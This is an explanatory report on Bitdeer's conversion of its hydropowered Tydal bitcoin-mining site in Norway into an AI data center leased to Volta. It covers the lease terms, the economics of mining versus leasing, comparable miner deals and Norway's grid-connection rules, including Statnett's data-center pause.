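# Norway's Tydal campus and the conversion of Nordic bitcoin-mining sites to AI data centers

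## The Tydal site, the companies and the basic terms

Tydal Data Center is a hydropowered computing site in Tydal, a municipality of about 770 people in Trøndelag, central Norway. It opened in 2021 and housed bitcoin-mining machines for several years. Its current owner, the Singapore company Bitdeer, has removed them and is rebuilding the site for artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2026 Bitdeer announced that it had leased most of the site for 16 years to Volta, a start-up less than a year old. Volta will fill the halls with Nvidia computers and rent them to an AI company, identified in press reports as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

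Bitcoin miners in several countries are attempting the same conversion. They already have large, working power connections, which AI companies struggle to get quickly. They mostly lack a building fit for AI computers and a tenant willing to pay for one. Much of the public information about Tydal comes from Bitdeer, a Nasdaq-listed company with an interest in how the project looks to investors, so its figures need checking against each other and against outside accounts.

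### What a mine does and what an AI data center does

A mining rig is a single-purpose computer that earns bitcoin by guessing numbers. It takes a summary of recent transactions, adds an arbitrary number, runs the result through a fixed formula and checks whether the output falls below a threshold that the bitcoin network sets. The guess almost always fails, and the rig tries another number, many trillions of times a second. The first miner to find a number that works collects newly issued bitcoin. No guess depends on the one before it, so an operator can cut the power to a rig at any moment and lose only the income from the time it is off.

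Interruptions are much more disruptive to AI computing than to mining. To train a model, engineers spread one long calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If a single chip fails, the whole run may stop, and the engineers have to restart it from the last saved copy. Interruptions are at least as disruptive when a finished model is serving the public, because people are waiting for answers. The equipment also costs far more than mining rigs, which makes every idle hour expensive. An AI tenant will normally want backup power and backup cooling, and many mines have neither.

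A mining hall exchanges so little data with the outside world that an ordinary business internet line can serve it, while an AI hall needs very fast connections between its racks and high-capacity fiber to the outside, preferably along more than one route. Haakon Bryhni, chairman of Tydal Data Center, said in Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) that the company had leased dark fiber in many directions. Dark fiber is optical cable already in place that the lessee runs with its own equipment. He also said that the American customer would sell AI services to Europe, with many customers in Norway. If so, traffic in and out of Tydal will matter much more than it would for a site that only trained models.

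Mining rigs and AI servers both turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Fans can cool a mining rig, although some operators use water. Bitdeer is rebuilding Tydal for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of chips, whose NVL72 system packs 72 GPU packages (the processors that do most AI work) into one rack. Air cannot remove heat that concentrated, so liquid has to run through plates fixed to the chips, a method called direct-to-chip cooling.

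### From mining containers to AI halls

The site is on an 11.5-hectare industrial plot in Ås, a village about 25 km from the Swedish border, according to Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026). Bryhni told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that the data center draws 180 megawatts (MW), about half as much electricity as the city of Trondheim. The mining machines were already gone by then, so the figure is presumably the load once the new halls are full.

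Two Norwegian entrepreneurs, Bryhni and Lars Naas, founded the operating company, Tydal Data Center AS, in 2021. According to The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Acquires Its Bitcoin Mining Landlords in Norway for $30M+* (2024), the company's pitch to investors that year described a connection to a grid of nearly 500 MW, fed by local hydroelectric plants and wind farms. The capacity installed at the site since then is far smaller.

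Bitdeer dates its presence in Norway to 2018. It started as a customer, and by early 2024 it was renting land and capacity from Tydal Data Center and a sister company, Troll Housing AS. Its mining containers at Tydal and at Molde, near the west coast, had a combined electrical capacity of 134 MW. On 3 April 2024 Bitdeer agreed to buy all the shares in both landlords. The Energy Mag lists the price as $15 million in cash, a five-year loan of $15 million at 6% interest and 417,130 Bitdeer shares, then worth $3.3 million. The total is a little over $33 million, excluding a call option on a further $15 million of Bitdeer shares. For comparison, Bitdeer now estimates the remaining cost of the AI rebuild at Tydal at about $500 million.

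At the time of the purchase, Bitdeer was already adding 175 MW of mining capacity at Tydal and expected to finish in mid-2025. It then described the new halls as using immersion cooling, in which rigs sit in tanks of non-conductive liquid. The company's update for October 2025, as summarized by TipRanks, reports a completed and fully energized 175 MW "hydro-cooling" site, where water cools the rigs. Either the design had changed or the first description was imprecise.

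In the same update, Bitdeer reported that the new mining halls were complete and that the conversion of Tydal to AI was "under detailed planning and design". On 30 March 2026 Bitdeer (2026) announced a contract to convert the whole 180 MW site with Data Center Installations AS, a Norwegian contractor that is part of the Swedish group Sparc. It expected the work to be completed in December 2026. By that summer Bryhni had told the regional newspaper Adresseavisen that the mining computers were out and the rebuilding was under way. The expansion is therefore very unlikely to have mined at full capacity for more than a year.

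Bitdeer expects the converted Tydal site to be Norway's largest operating AI data center. It made that forecast in March, based on "information currently available", and a rival project could overtake the site. About 50 people work there now, and Digi.no reports that the company expects 100 jobs at the site once the new halls are ready, including the customers' own specialists.

### The lease in June and August

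On 29 June 2026 Bitdeer (2026) announced that its Norwegian subsidiary had signed a conditional lease for Tydal. The signing date is not public and may be somewhat earlier. The company did not name the tenant or give a price, and it warned that the lease was not yet in force. The lease depended on conditions outside Bitdeer's control, including that the tenant complete arrangements with its own customers and suppliers. Bitdeer expected it to take effect within a month. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site* gives the same account, and The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026) notes that Bitdeer's shares fell by roughly 7% on the day of the announcement.

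Five weeks later, on 4 August, Bitdeer (2026) named Volta and published the terms. The announcement implies that Volta had met the June conditions, because Bitdeer had promised the details only once the lease took effect, but the company did not say so outright. Banks had yet to provide letters of credit, which are promises to pay the landlord up to a limit if the tenant does not. Bitdeer may terminate the agreement if Volta misses certain milestones for that support. The lease was still among the highlights of Bitdeer's third-quarter results on 10 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026).

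The agreement is a colocation lease, in which Bitdeer rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant, Volta, brings its own computers. Volta is to receive 121 MW of IT capacity (the power available to the computers themselves) in four data halls. Bitdeer aims to hand over half on 31 December 2026 and the rest on 31 March 2027.

Gross capacity includes the power used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment. Bitdeer estimates it at 133 MW for the leased halls, the figure that many press reports use. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power it uses divided by the power its computers use. For Tydal, 133 divided by 121 is 1.10, or about 1 MW of overhead for every 10 MW of computing, which matches the "approximately 1.1" that Bitdeer advertises. The match shows only that Bitdeer's figures are consistent with one another, because the halls' PUE can't be measured until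 they are running. Bitdeer retains a further 47 MW of gross capacity for two later halls.

Bitdeer expects about $4.7 billion in rent and service fees over the 16 years, and Volta will also reimburse it for electricity. Volta can extend the lease once, by eight years, which would bring the total to about $8.0 billion.

Scandinavian coverage gives three different values for the deal in Norwegian kroner. Evertiq reports about 45 billion, Digi.no reports 55 billion, and Nordic Property News' *AI giant signs deal for Norwegian data center worth NOK 95 billion* gives the figure in its title. At roughly 9.5 kroner to the dollar, the rate implied by Nordic Property News' conversions, the deal's $4.7 billion is about 45 billion kroner. Digi.no attributes its 55 billion to the company, but the figure looks like a mistake, since Digi.no's total of 76 billion for the extended lease fits the 9.5 rate.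 The 95 billion is the value of a different contract, Volta's $10 billion sale of computing capacity to its customer.

### The companies

Bitdeer is the landlord and keeps full ownership of the campus. It holds the lease through Tydal Data Center AS. Bryhni stayed on as chairman after the sale. Bitdeer's founder, Jihan Wu, had earlier co-founded Bitmain, a large manufacturer of mining hardware. Bitdeer mines bitcoin, runs data centers and sells AI computing over the internet, though its AI business was very small when planning for Tydal began. In October 2025 it had 584 GPUs, about enough for eight NVL72 racks.

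The tenant is Volta Tydal AS, a subsidiary of Volta Infra Holdings. Ricard Boada and Sofia Gumuzio, former infrastructure executives at the asset manager Brookfield, founded Volta in early 2026 and run it from London, Palo Alto and New York, according to *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Digi.no, citing Volta's website, places the head office in Singapore. In August 2026 Volta raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Altimeter, Nvidia and Michael Dell.

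Volta leases out AI capacity and helps customers finance expensive chips, according to Nordic Property News. At Tydal it rents halls from Bitdeer, which owns no AI computers there, and supplies a customer that wants computing without owning a building. If the whole $10 billion contract pays for the 121 MW at Tydal over the reported six years, the customer will pay about $13.8 million a year for each megawatt of IT capacity. Bitdeer's rent averages $2.4 million per megawatt a year. Volta must pay for the computers, electricity and loan interest out of the difference before it earns anything.

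Dell Technologies supplies the equipment, and Nvidia designs the chips inside it. Bryhni told Digi.no that close cooperation with Nvidia had been important in winning the contract. Nvidia and Michael Dell, Dell's founder and chief executive, also own shares in Volta, the tenant, so some of the money invested in Volta can return to the suppliers as orders. Such arrangements are common in the AI industry and are not necessarily unsound, but a supplier's investment is weaker evidence of Volta's prospects than an investment from a firm with nothing to sell it.

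### The evidence that Anthropic is the customer

None of the companies at Tydal has named the end customer. Bitdeer called it "a leading AI lab" in its announcement, and Tydal Data Center's Norwegian statement adds only that the lab is American. Bryhni told Digi.no on 4 August that he would gladly have named the customer but that the contract forbade it.

Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the deal was not public, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*. Volta itself announced a $10 billion deal with an unnamed AI lab, to be delivered with Bitdeer. WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) attributes only Anthropic's name and the six-year term to the anonymous sources, and adds that neither Volta nor Anthropic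 had publicly confirmed the customer's identity as of 5 August.

Later articles identified Anthropic as the customer more firmly, without adding evidence. On 5 August Fossen (2026), in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*, still wrote that the customer was probably Anthropic. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*, states the deal as fact, though the text credits Bloomberg. By 27 August Stanciuc was describing Anthropic as Volta's "anchor customer" without qualification, and Forkast likewise lists the Norwegian capacity among Anthropic's supplies. These reports probably all go back to Bloomberg and should count as one source. On 20 October Evertiq referred only to "an American AI laboratory".

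Anthropic had an obvious chance to confirm the deal on 26 October 2026, when it published the 318-page prospectus for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) highlights Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and Broadcom as suppliers and infrastructure partners, but not Volta. That omission means little, because a $10 billion contract would be less than 2% of Anthropic's $542 billion to $567 billion in commitments for future computing and infrastructure, small enough to be left out of a news story.

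Forlini also describes a new program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the real estate, power and facilities and Anthropic leases the computing from them. Tydal would fit that description, but Bloomberg reported the six-year Volta contract in early August, before Anthropic began making the program's commitments, on five-year leases, around 30 September.

Nothing published during the autumn seems to have settled who Volta's customer is. It is probably Anthropic, since Bloomberg's report fits everything the companies have disclosed, but this remains unconfirmed. The customer's identity also matters to the lease, because a company as young as Volta can keep paying rent on this scale only if its own customer pays.

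## Deciding whether to stop mining and lease to AI companies

The owner of a working bitcoin mine can keep mining, which needs no tenant and brings in money every day. That income rises and falls with the bitcoin price and shrinks whenever other miners add machines. Leasing to an AI company replaces it with rent agreed years ahead. But before collecting any rent, the owner has to switch off the rigs, borrow money, rebuild the halls and hand them over in working order.

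### Mining income since the 2024 halving

The bitcoin network pays miners in new coins for each block, a batch of transactions added to the public ledger about every ten minutes. This payment halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. The latest halving, in April 2024, cut it from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin. Miners also collect transaction fees, but these added only 0.61% to the reward in the second half of November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

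Hashprice is what a miner earns per day, before costs, for each unit of computing speed, usually one petahash per second (PH/s), or a thousand trillion guesses a second. It depends on the bitcoin price, the reward, and difficulty, which is the network's setting for how rare a winning guess is. The software resets difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, to keep blocks arriving at the same pace however many machines are guessing. As a result, each existing rig earns less bitcoin when miners plug in more rigs.

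About ten days after the halving, hashprice was $49.44, half its level just before the halving, according to Harper's *Hashrate Index Roundup (April 29, 2024)* (2024). That was a record low at the time. In November 2025 it fell to another record low, below $35, according to TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Falls to Record Low* (2025). A year later it was still about $33, as estimated in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026). It then dropped sharply, to $25.93 on 29 November 2026 and $19.04 on 6 December, the latest figure in Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026).

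Competition accounts for more of the fall in hashprice since April 2024 than the bitcoin price does. One PH/s earned 0.00079 bitcoin a day then and earns about 0.00044 now, 45% less, mostly because difficulty has risen. Dividing each hashprice by the bitcoin earned gives a coin price of about $62,600 in April 2024 and $43,700 on 6 December, a fall of 30%. The December figure is close to the market price, which fell to $40,907 on 5 December before recovering a little, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026).

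The next difficulty adjustment will probably help miners slightly. Belov cites an estimate that difficulty will fall by 6.59%, which would raise hashprice to about $20.40 if the bitcoin price stayed the same.

### A mine the size of Tydal

If the 133 MW of gross capacity leased to Volta powered mining rigs instead, and the rigs used 15 joules per trillion guesses (a terahash), they would produce 8.9 million terahashes per second (133 million watts divided by 15), or 8.9 exahashes per second (EH/s). This assumes a fairly modern fleet. According to the specifications Belov quotes, Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP uses 13.5 joules per terahash and the older S19K Pro uses 23. The estimate is slightly too high because cooling would take some of the power.

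At $19.04 per PH/s, the fleet would bring in about $169,000 a day, or $62 million a year. It would use about 1.17 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year, which would cost $47 million at 4 US cents per kWh, including grid charges. That price is an illustrative assumption, not Tydal's actual tariff. About $15 million a year would be left for wages, repairs and new rigs. At 5 cents per kWh, just over $3 million would be left, and at 5.3 cents nothing would be left.

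Tydal's published rent averages $202 a month per kilowatt of IT capacity. Given 3% annual increases, it starts at about $160, or $232 million in the first full year for 121 MW. Volta also reimburses the cost of electricity. Bitdeer expects to keep about 90% of the rent, which would be $209 million, after direct operating costs, property taxes and insurance. The lease brings in about 20 cents per kWh of site capacity, compared with 5.3 cents from mining before the miner pays for power.

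The owner has to pay for the rebuilding out of the rent. Bitdeer put the remaining cost at about $500 million in August. If an owner borrowed all of it at 8% and repaid it in equal installments over ten years, the payments would be about $75 million a year. Ten years is a sensible limit because Volta can leave then without paying a fee. After the payments, the owner would have about $135 million a year left, nine times the mine's $15 million. At 12%, the payments would rise to about $88 million a year, and leasing would still bring in far more than mining.

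This calculation applies to an owner in Bitdeer's position in August 2026, who has already paid for part of the work. An owner starting from scratch would have to add that earlier spending and the mining income lost while the halls were out of use. At early November's hashprice, the example fleet would have cleared about $5 million a month after electricity, so six or nine months out of use would have cost about $30 million or $45 million, which is small compared with $500 million.

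### Inputs that would reverse the result

Hashprice matters most. The table applies past hashprices to the same 8.9 EH/s fleet, with electricity at 4 cents throughout.

| Date | Hashprice per PH/s per day | Mining revenue per year | Left after electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the April 2024 halving | about $99 | about $320 million | about $274 million |
| 29 April 2024 | $49.44 | $160 million | $113 million |
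| Early November 2026 | about $33.10 | $107 million | $61 million |
| 29 November 2026 | $25.93 | $84 million | $37 million |
| 6 December 2026 | $19.04 | $62 million | $15 million |

Mining would match the $135 million from leasing at a hashprice of about $56. At the current difficulty, that would take a bitcoin price of about $128,000, nearly three times the early December level. A hashprice that high probably wouldn't last, since miners respond to high prices by adding machines, and the next few difficulty resets would bring it down again. But the first row shows that an owner with these rigs and this rent would have done better by mining in early 2024, although the rigs then in use were generally less efficient.

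At December's hashprice, cheap electricity alone can't make mining as profitable as leasing. Even with free power, the mine would take in $62 million a year, less than half of what the lease leaves after loan payments. More efficient rigs would help, but they would have to use about 5 joules per terahash, compared with 13.5 for the S21 XP, and other miners would soon buy them too.

A higher building cost is a more realistic threat. In this example, the two options break even when the conversion costs about $1.3 billion, or $10.8 million per megawatt of IT capacity. Developers commonly quote about that much for an AI data center built from scratch. An owner with a good grid connection but halls unusable for AI therefore faces a much closer decision than Bitdeer did, unless the tenant signs a lease long enough to spread the debt over more than ten years.

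Conversion also carries the risk that the rent never arrives, in which case the owner would still owe $75 million a year on the loan. When the two outcomes are weighted by their probability, conversion beats mining at December's hashprice as long as the chance of receiving no rent is below about 57%. At early November's hashprice, the limit is about 35%. Most owners that could go bankrupt without the rent should want a much lower risk than these limits, which is why they ask for guarantees. A delay would be less serious, but each month that the whole Tydal lease slips would postpone about $19 million of rent.

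### The leases North American miners have signed

Listed miners signed their first large group of AI contracts in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the terms the companies announced at the time, without later additions, and includes Tydal for comparison. CoreWeave and Fluidstack, like Volta, rent halls and supply computing to AI companies. A guarantor promises to cover some of the payments if the tenant fails.

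| Site owner | Tenant | IT capacity | Length | Announced value | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | about 590 MW | 12 years | $10.2 billion | No outside guarantor |
| Galaxy | CoreWeave | 526 MW | 15 years | over $15 billion | No outside guarantor |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack | about 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | Google, up to $3.2 billion |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | Google |
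| Cipher | Fluidstack | 168 MW | 10 years | $3.0 billion | Google, up to $1.4 billion |
| IREN | Microsoft | 200 MW | about 5 years | $9.7 billion | None; Microsoft prepays 20% |
| Bitdeer (Tydal) | Volta | 121 MW | 16 years | $4.7 billion | Banks, about $1.3 billion expected |

IREN's $9.7 billion contract differs from the others because IREN buys the GPUs and sells Microsoft the computing, so the money has to cover the chips as well as the building. The other North American contracts average roughly $120 to $160 per kilowatt a month, well below Tydal's $202. Tydal isn't necessarily the better deal, because its payment includes a service fee and some running costs that tenants elsewhere often pay separately, and a young tenant may have to offer more to get a site.

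The move to AI expanded in 2026. Hut 8's AI contracts had reached $26.6 billion by August, nearly four times the value of the lease in the table, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Listed miners sold more than 32,000 bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Core Scientific has gone furthest of the six. It plans to end its own mining by 31 December 2026, according to a summary of its quarterly filing published alongside EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). It sold 3,374 bitcoin in the first nine months of the year and had 32 left at the end of September.

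Share prices have given managers another reason to convert. ChinaTechNews.com reports that a group of mining stocks rose 56% in early 2026 while bitcoin fell 17%, because investors increasingly valued miners for their power connections. Bitdeer's shares jumped 23% in premarket trading on the day it published the Tydal terms, though they then dropped, according to The Block's headline. A company's shares can rise when it announces a lease, long before it has shown that it can build the halls or collect the rent.

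### Reasons to keep mining

Every miner that leaves makes mining a little more profitable for those that stay. Difficulty fell 19.9% between its November 2025 peak and the summer of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com. That drop alone gave miners that kept running about 25% more bitcoin per machine. But by 27 November difficulty had climbed back to within about 7% of the peak, according to figures from BTC Mining Markets. Other miners had evidently replaced most of the lost computing power, so an owner can't count on departures to AI to restore mining income.

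Some companies are still committed to bitcoin. American Bitcoin (2026) called itself a "Bitcoin accumulation platform" in its third-quarter results. Hut 8 set up American Bitcoin in 2025 and took a majority stake, which allowed Hut 8 to develop AI sites itself while keeping an interest in mining. Many mines also have no realistic alternative to mining, because their fiber links or power supply would not satisfy an AI tenant.

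The risk that tenants will default is a stronger argument against leasing than a possible bitcoin recovery. S&P and Moody's both rated CoreWeave below investment grade in 2025, which means the agencies saw a substantial risk of default, and two of the largest contracts in the table depend on CoreWeave's credit alone. Fluidstack was a small private company when it signed its leases, and Google's guarantee made them much easier to finance. But that guarantee covers a little under half of the contract value at TeraWulf and Cipher, and the expected bank support at Tydal covers about 28%. These amounts may be enough to repay the builders' loans, but they wouldn't replace the profits promised for the later years.

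Late delivery has already hurt one of these partnerships. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer had fallen behind on a data center, which press reports identified as Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. Core Scientific had years of experience with large mining sites, which is limited preparation for building AI halls to a tenant's deadline. Miners have also yet to earn much of the headline value of these deals. In its results of 4 November 2026, Hut 8 (2026) still described its contracted projects as advancing toward delivery.

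### Bitdeer's bet on both businesses

Unlike Core Scientific, which plans to stop mining entirely, Bitdeer was adding rigs elsewhere while it emptied Tydal. Bitdeer's own machines averaged 79.6 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026, up 173.5% from a year earlier, according to Jones (2026) in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens*. The example fleet for Tydal would be about a ninth of that hashrate.

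The two policies are compatible up to a point. Bitdeer (2026) told investors on its second-quarter call that it could mine at a site until an AI data center there was ready, so it can earn revenue from the power connection in the meantime. Bitdeer also designs and makes its own rigs, so it can expand without paying another manufacturer's profit margin. Even with these advantages, mining is unprofitable at the latest hashprice, and Bitdeer has to remove the rigs once rebuilding begins.

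Bitdeer's larger fleet earned little in the third quarter. Revenue rose 89% to $320.7 million, but the cost of producing it more than doubled, to $309.9 million. Gross profit was $10.8 million, or 3.4% of revenue, compared with 23.4% a year earlier. Bitdeer attributed the lower margin mainly to higher electricity bills and to depreciation, the accounting charge for rigs as they age. It lost $125.5 million overall. Adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, interest and several other costs, rose to $69.6 million, but a miner has to keep spending money to replace its rigs.

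Whether the loss widened or narrowed depends on which figure is used for the same quarter of 2025. Jones and EconoTimes both give a loss of $30.1 million, while reports at the time gave $266.7 million. A later restatement under different accounting rules may explain the difference. The collapse in gross margin is clearer evidence of trouble in the mining business, because gross margin excludes changes in the value of the company's financial instruments.

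A fall in the bitcoin price has since made matters worse. Bitdeer mined 3,855 bitcoin in the quarter, alone and through what it calls co-mining, for revenue of $277 million, or about $72,000 per coin. At 6 December's price of about $43,700, the same output would bring in roughly $168 million. The $109 million difference is about ten times the quarter's gross profit, so Bitdeer would make a gross loss unless it switched off its least efficient rigs or cut costs in other ways.

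Bitdeer's AI cloud business brought in $20.4 million, up from $1.8 million a year earlier. Bitdeer reported about $2.9 billion in signed commitments for that business, but most of that revenue depends on equipment it has yet to install. Tydal's rent would start at about $58 million a quarter with all four halls open, and Bitdeer expects to keep about $52 million of it before depreciation and interest.

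Jones cites the research firm OptimistFi, which argues that Bitdeer has to turn its sites into lasting gross profit before construction spending overwhelms shareholders. At the end of September the company had $213.7 million in cash, some of it restricted, less than half of its August estimate of the remaining spending on Tydal. It will have to borrow to finish the halls, and weak mining results make borrowing harder.

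## Checking the power supply and the grid connection

A bitcoin mine's main value to an AI company is its power connection, because getting a new connection of more than 100 MW can take years.

The price of electricity matters much less to the tenant than to the miner. At 4 US cents per kWh, the example mine in the previous section would spend about three-quarters of its December revenue on power. One megawatt of IT capacity at Tydal would use about 9,600 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year including cooling, which would cost about $390,000 at the same price. Volta's customer would pay about $13.8 million a year for that megawatt if the whole reported contract is for Tydal, so electricity would be less than 3% of the bill. An AI company can therefore pay much more for power than a miner can, but it loses far more by waiting for a connection.

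Other owners of industrial buildings also see an opportunity in data centers. T1 Energy, a maker of solar panels and batteries, announced in March 2026 that it had obtained a 50 MW grid connection for an existing building in Mo i Rana, in northern Norway, according to Datacenter Forum's *T1 Energy Secures 50MW Grid connection for Norwegian Data Center* (2026).

### How a large user gets grid capacity in Norway

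An applicant starts with the local grid company, which signs the connection agreement and continues to deal with the customer. Tensio owns the regional network in most of Trøndelag. According to Statnett's *Always contact your local grid owner first*, if an applicant needs at least 5 MW or 20 million kWh a year, the local company must ask Statnett, the state-owned operator of the national transmission grid, whether that grid has room. Tydal's 180 MW is 36 times the 5 MW threshold.

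The size of the load also affects where it connects. Under a rule set out in Statnett (2022), new users should normally connect to the regional grid at 132 kilovolts (kV), and Statnett would consider a direct connection to the transmission grid for loads starting at about 200 to 300 MW. A new site of Tydal's size would therefore normally connect to the regional grid. Tydal opened before the rule, so the rule doesn't establish what voltage Tydal uses.

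The next step is a maturity test, meant to separate real projects from speculative ones. Elvia's *Bransjens modenhetskriterier*, a list of criteria from the grid company for the Oslo region, requires a named customer, a stated purpose, outline plans of the facility and a schedule. A project that passes gets a maturity date, which decides its place in the queue. Fagne's *Beste praksis modenhetskriterier revidert juni 2026* (2026), an industry guide from a grid company in western Norway, covers the later steps from the queue to reservation and the start of construction.

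A place in the queue or a reservation belongs only to the named customer. If the customer changes, Elvia requires a new assessment and a new maturity date, so a developer can't simply sell its place to an AI company. Bitdeer bought the shares of Tydal Data Center AS, so the same company remained in charge of the site, and Volta is its tenant. The grid customer has therefore probably stayed the same.

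The grid companies then decide whether the connection would be "driftsmessig forsvarleg", or operationally sound. *Kva vil det seie at det er «driftsmessig forsvarleg» å kople til*, an explainer from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, links this to the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to keep working when any single component fails. If the grid can't meet the standard with the new load, the customer may still be able to connect if it lets the grid company disconnect it or limit its power use. A miner can easily accept this condition, but an AI tenant would need batteries, generators or a discount.

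Statnett describes three possible outcomes for a mature project:

- If the existing grid has room, Statnett reserves capacity in it at once.
- If an upgrade already under way will create room, Statnett reserves capacity in the planned grid, and the customer waits for the work to finish.
- If neither applies, the project joins the capacity queue, with no promised date.

The wait for a grid connection depends mostly on location. Where the grid has spare capacity, the customer may need only a local line and a substation, which usually take a year or more. Where the region needs a new transmission line, planning, licensing and construction have commonly taken around a decade.

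An applicant can also lose either kind of reservation if the project falls behind schedule. Statnett canceled one held by Svabo Industrinett, a company that had ordered capacity for another customer, and had released the capacity to others by the time the dispute reached the energy regulator, RME. In December 2025, RME ruled that Statnett had acted lawfully. The customer appealed, and RME (2026) sent the case to the national energy appeals board in June.

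Statnett tightened its maturity requirements for loads of 100 MW or more from 1 July 2026. Statnett's *Strengere modenhetskrav og oppfølging for forbruk større eller lik 100 MW* (2026) applies these even to projects that already have a reservation or a place in the queue, with transitional rules to let them adapt. A reserved site is therefore worth less to a buyer than one that already has power. The buyer can check part of a seller's claims independently against Statnett's overview of mature projects. The energy minister referred to this overview in Stortinget's *Svar på spørsmål nr. 2086* (2025), when a member of parliament asked for data-center cases by municipality.

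### The queue and the November 2026 pause

About 800 MW of data-center capacity was connected to the Norwegian grid in November 2026, according to Statnett's figures in Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). Another 4,200 MW was reserved, 9,100 MW was in the queue, and Statnett had inquiries for 18,000 MW more. The unconnected projects total 31,300 MW, while Norway's peak electricity demand for all uses is a little over 25,000 MW.

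The Norwegian Government's mid-2025 strategy, *A data centre industry for a greener future*, listed 2,691 MW of grid capacity as reserved and 4,390 MW as queued. In less than a year and a half, reservations rose by more than half and the queue more than doubled.

Many of these projects will never be built, and some developers probably apply in several places for the same data center. Reynir Johannesson, who heads the trade association Norsk datasenterindustri, complained in Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026) that the government was using the queue as a justification without doing anything to clear it. He said that Poland had cut its queue by 90% in a few months by making applicants put up money. His complaint doesn't account for Statnett's tougher test for large loads, although that test had been in force for only four months. If Norway cleared out the weaker applications,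 grid connections would be easier to get, and existing ones like Tydal's would be worth less.

On 9 November Statnett went further and stopped making new reservations for data centers until 1 August 2027 at the latest. It also stopped processing new applications for technical approval of these facilities. Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) reports that Statnett also stopped processing pending applications to connect directly at 420 kV. On the same day the government announced that it would introduce licenses for data centers.

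Statnett's reasons include how data centers behave as well as their size. Software can change their power use very quickly, and they are sensitive to grid disturbances. If many disconnected at once after a brief fault, the sudden loss of demand could turn a small problem into a large one. Statnett plans rules, which RME must approve, on when data centers may disconnect and how fast their consumption may change.

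Evertiq reports that the pause does not affect existing connections or facilities whose technical design Statnett has already approved. It also made exceptions for some smaller projects and some that were about to open. A reservation alone did not exempt a project, and in November only 6 of the 24 reservations due for connection before 1 August escaped the pause (Sævold, 2026, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*). Statnett had been less strict during an earlier shortage. In a June letter to RME, *Svarbrev* (2026), it put new reservations on hold north of the Svartisen glacier but let every project with a reservation keep it.

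The announcement nearly delayed Tydal, even though the site had been drawing power for five years. Viseth (2026), in *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt*, reports that it could have meant a breach of contract and large costs for the site, and that it took some hectic hours to become clear that Tydal could start as planned. Her article links to Sævold's list at this point, which suggests that Tydal is one of the six. If so, Statnett was treating at least part of the rebuilt campus as a new connection. That would make sense technically, because thousands of GPUs working in step load the grid very differently from mining rigs.

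A mine's existing grid connection gets its buyer past the queue, but replacing the rigs with AI computers may still require a new technical approval. If all four leased halls had been delayed until 1 August, Bitdeer would have had to wait for a little over $100 million in rent, assuming it would otherwise have met its handover dates. In *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* (Sævold, 2026), Bryhni called eight months "an eternity in the AI industry". He told Viseth that Tydal had followed Statnett's newest technical requirements and would probably meet many of the coming license conditions too. The two later halls, which Bitdeer plans for the second half of 2027, may still be subject to rules that have not yet been written.

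### Tydal's substation and two grid connections

Bitdeer reported that the 175 MW of new mining capacity at Tydal was fully energized by October 2025. If so, the local grid has already carried nearly the whole load planned for the AI campus, which is better evidence that it can supply the campus than any capacity reservation. Digi.no reports that the site has secured 180 MW.

Baxtel's *BitDeer*, a directory entry for Tydal, adds that Bitdeer built its own substation in Norway. A substation uses transformers to lower the voltage of incoming power to a level the site's equipment can use. Large transformers can take years to arrive, so already having a substation saves time. But the entry is weak evidence, because nobody seems to have updated it since the rebuilding began. It still describes immersion cooling and mobile mining units.

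Nearby hydropower stations and transmission lines make a large supply plausible. State-owned Statkraft operates a chain of hydropower stations along the river Nea, including Nea, Tya and Vessingfoss in Tydal. Statnett's Nea substation, also in the municipality, is a junction on the transmission grid, with one line running west to Klæbu, near Trondheim, and a 420 kV line running east to Järpströmmen in Sweden.

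Bitdeer says the regional network includes 16 hydropower stations and a wind farm, probably Stokkfjellet in the neighboring municipality of Selbu. The 2021 investor pitch put the local grid at nearly 500 MW. If that figure refers to generating capacity, the average output would be well under 250 MW, because Norwegian hydropower and wind plants typically average less than half their maximum output over a year. The finished campus could use most of that output. In dry or calm periods, Tydal would depend on power from elsewhere, so the long-distance lines matter at least as much as the local stations.

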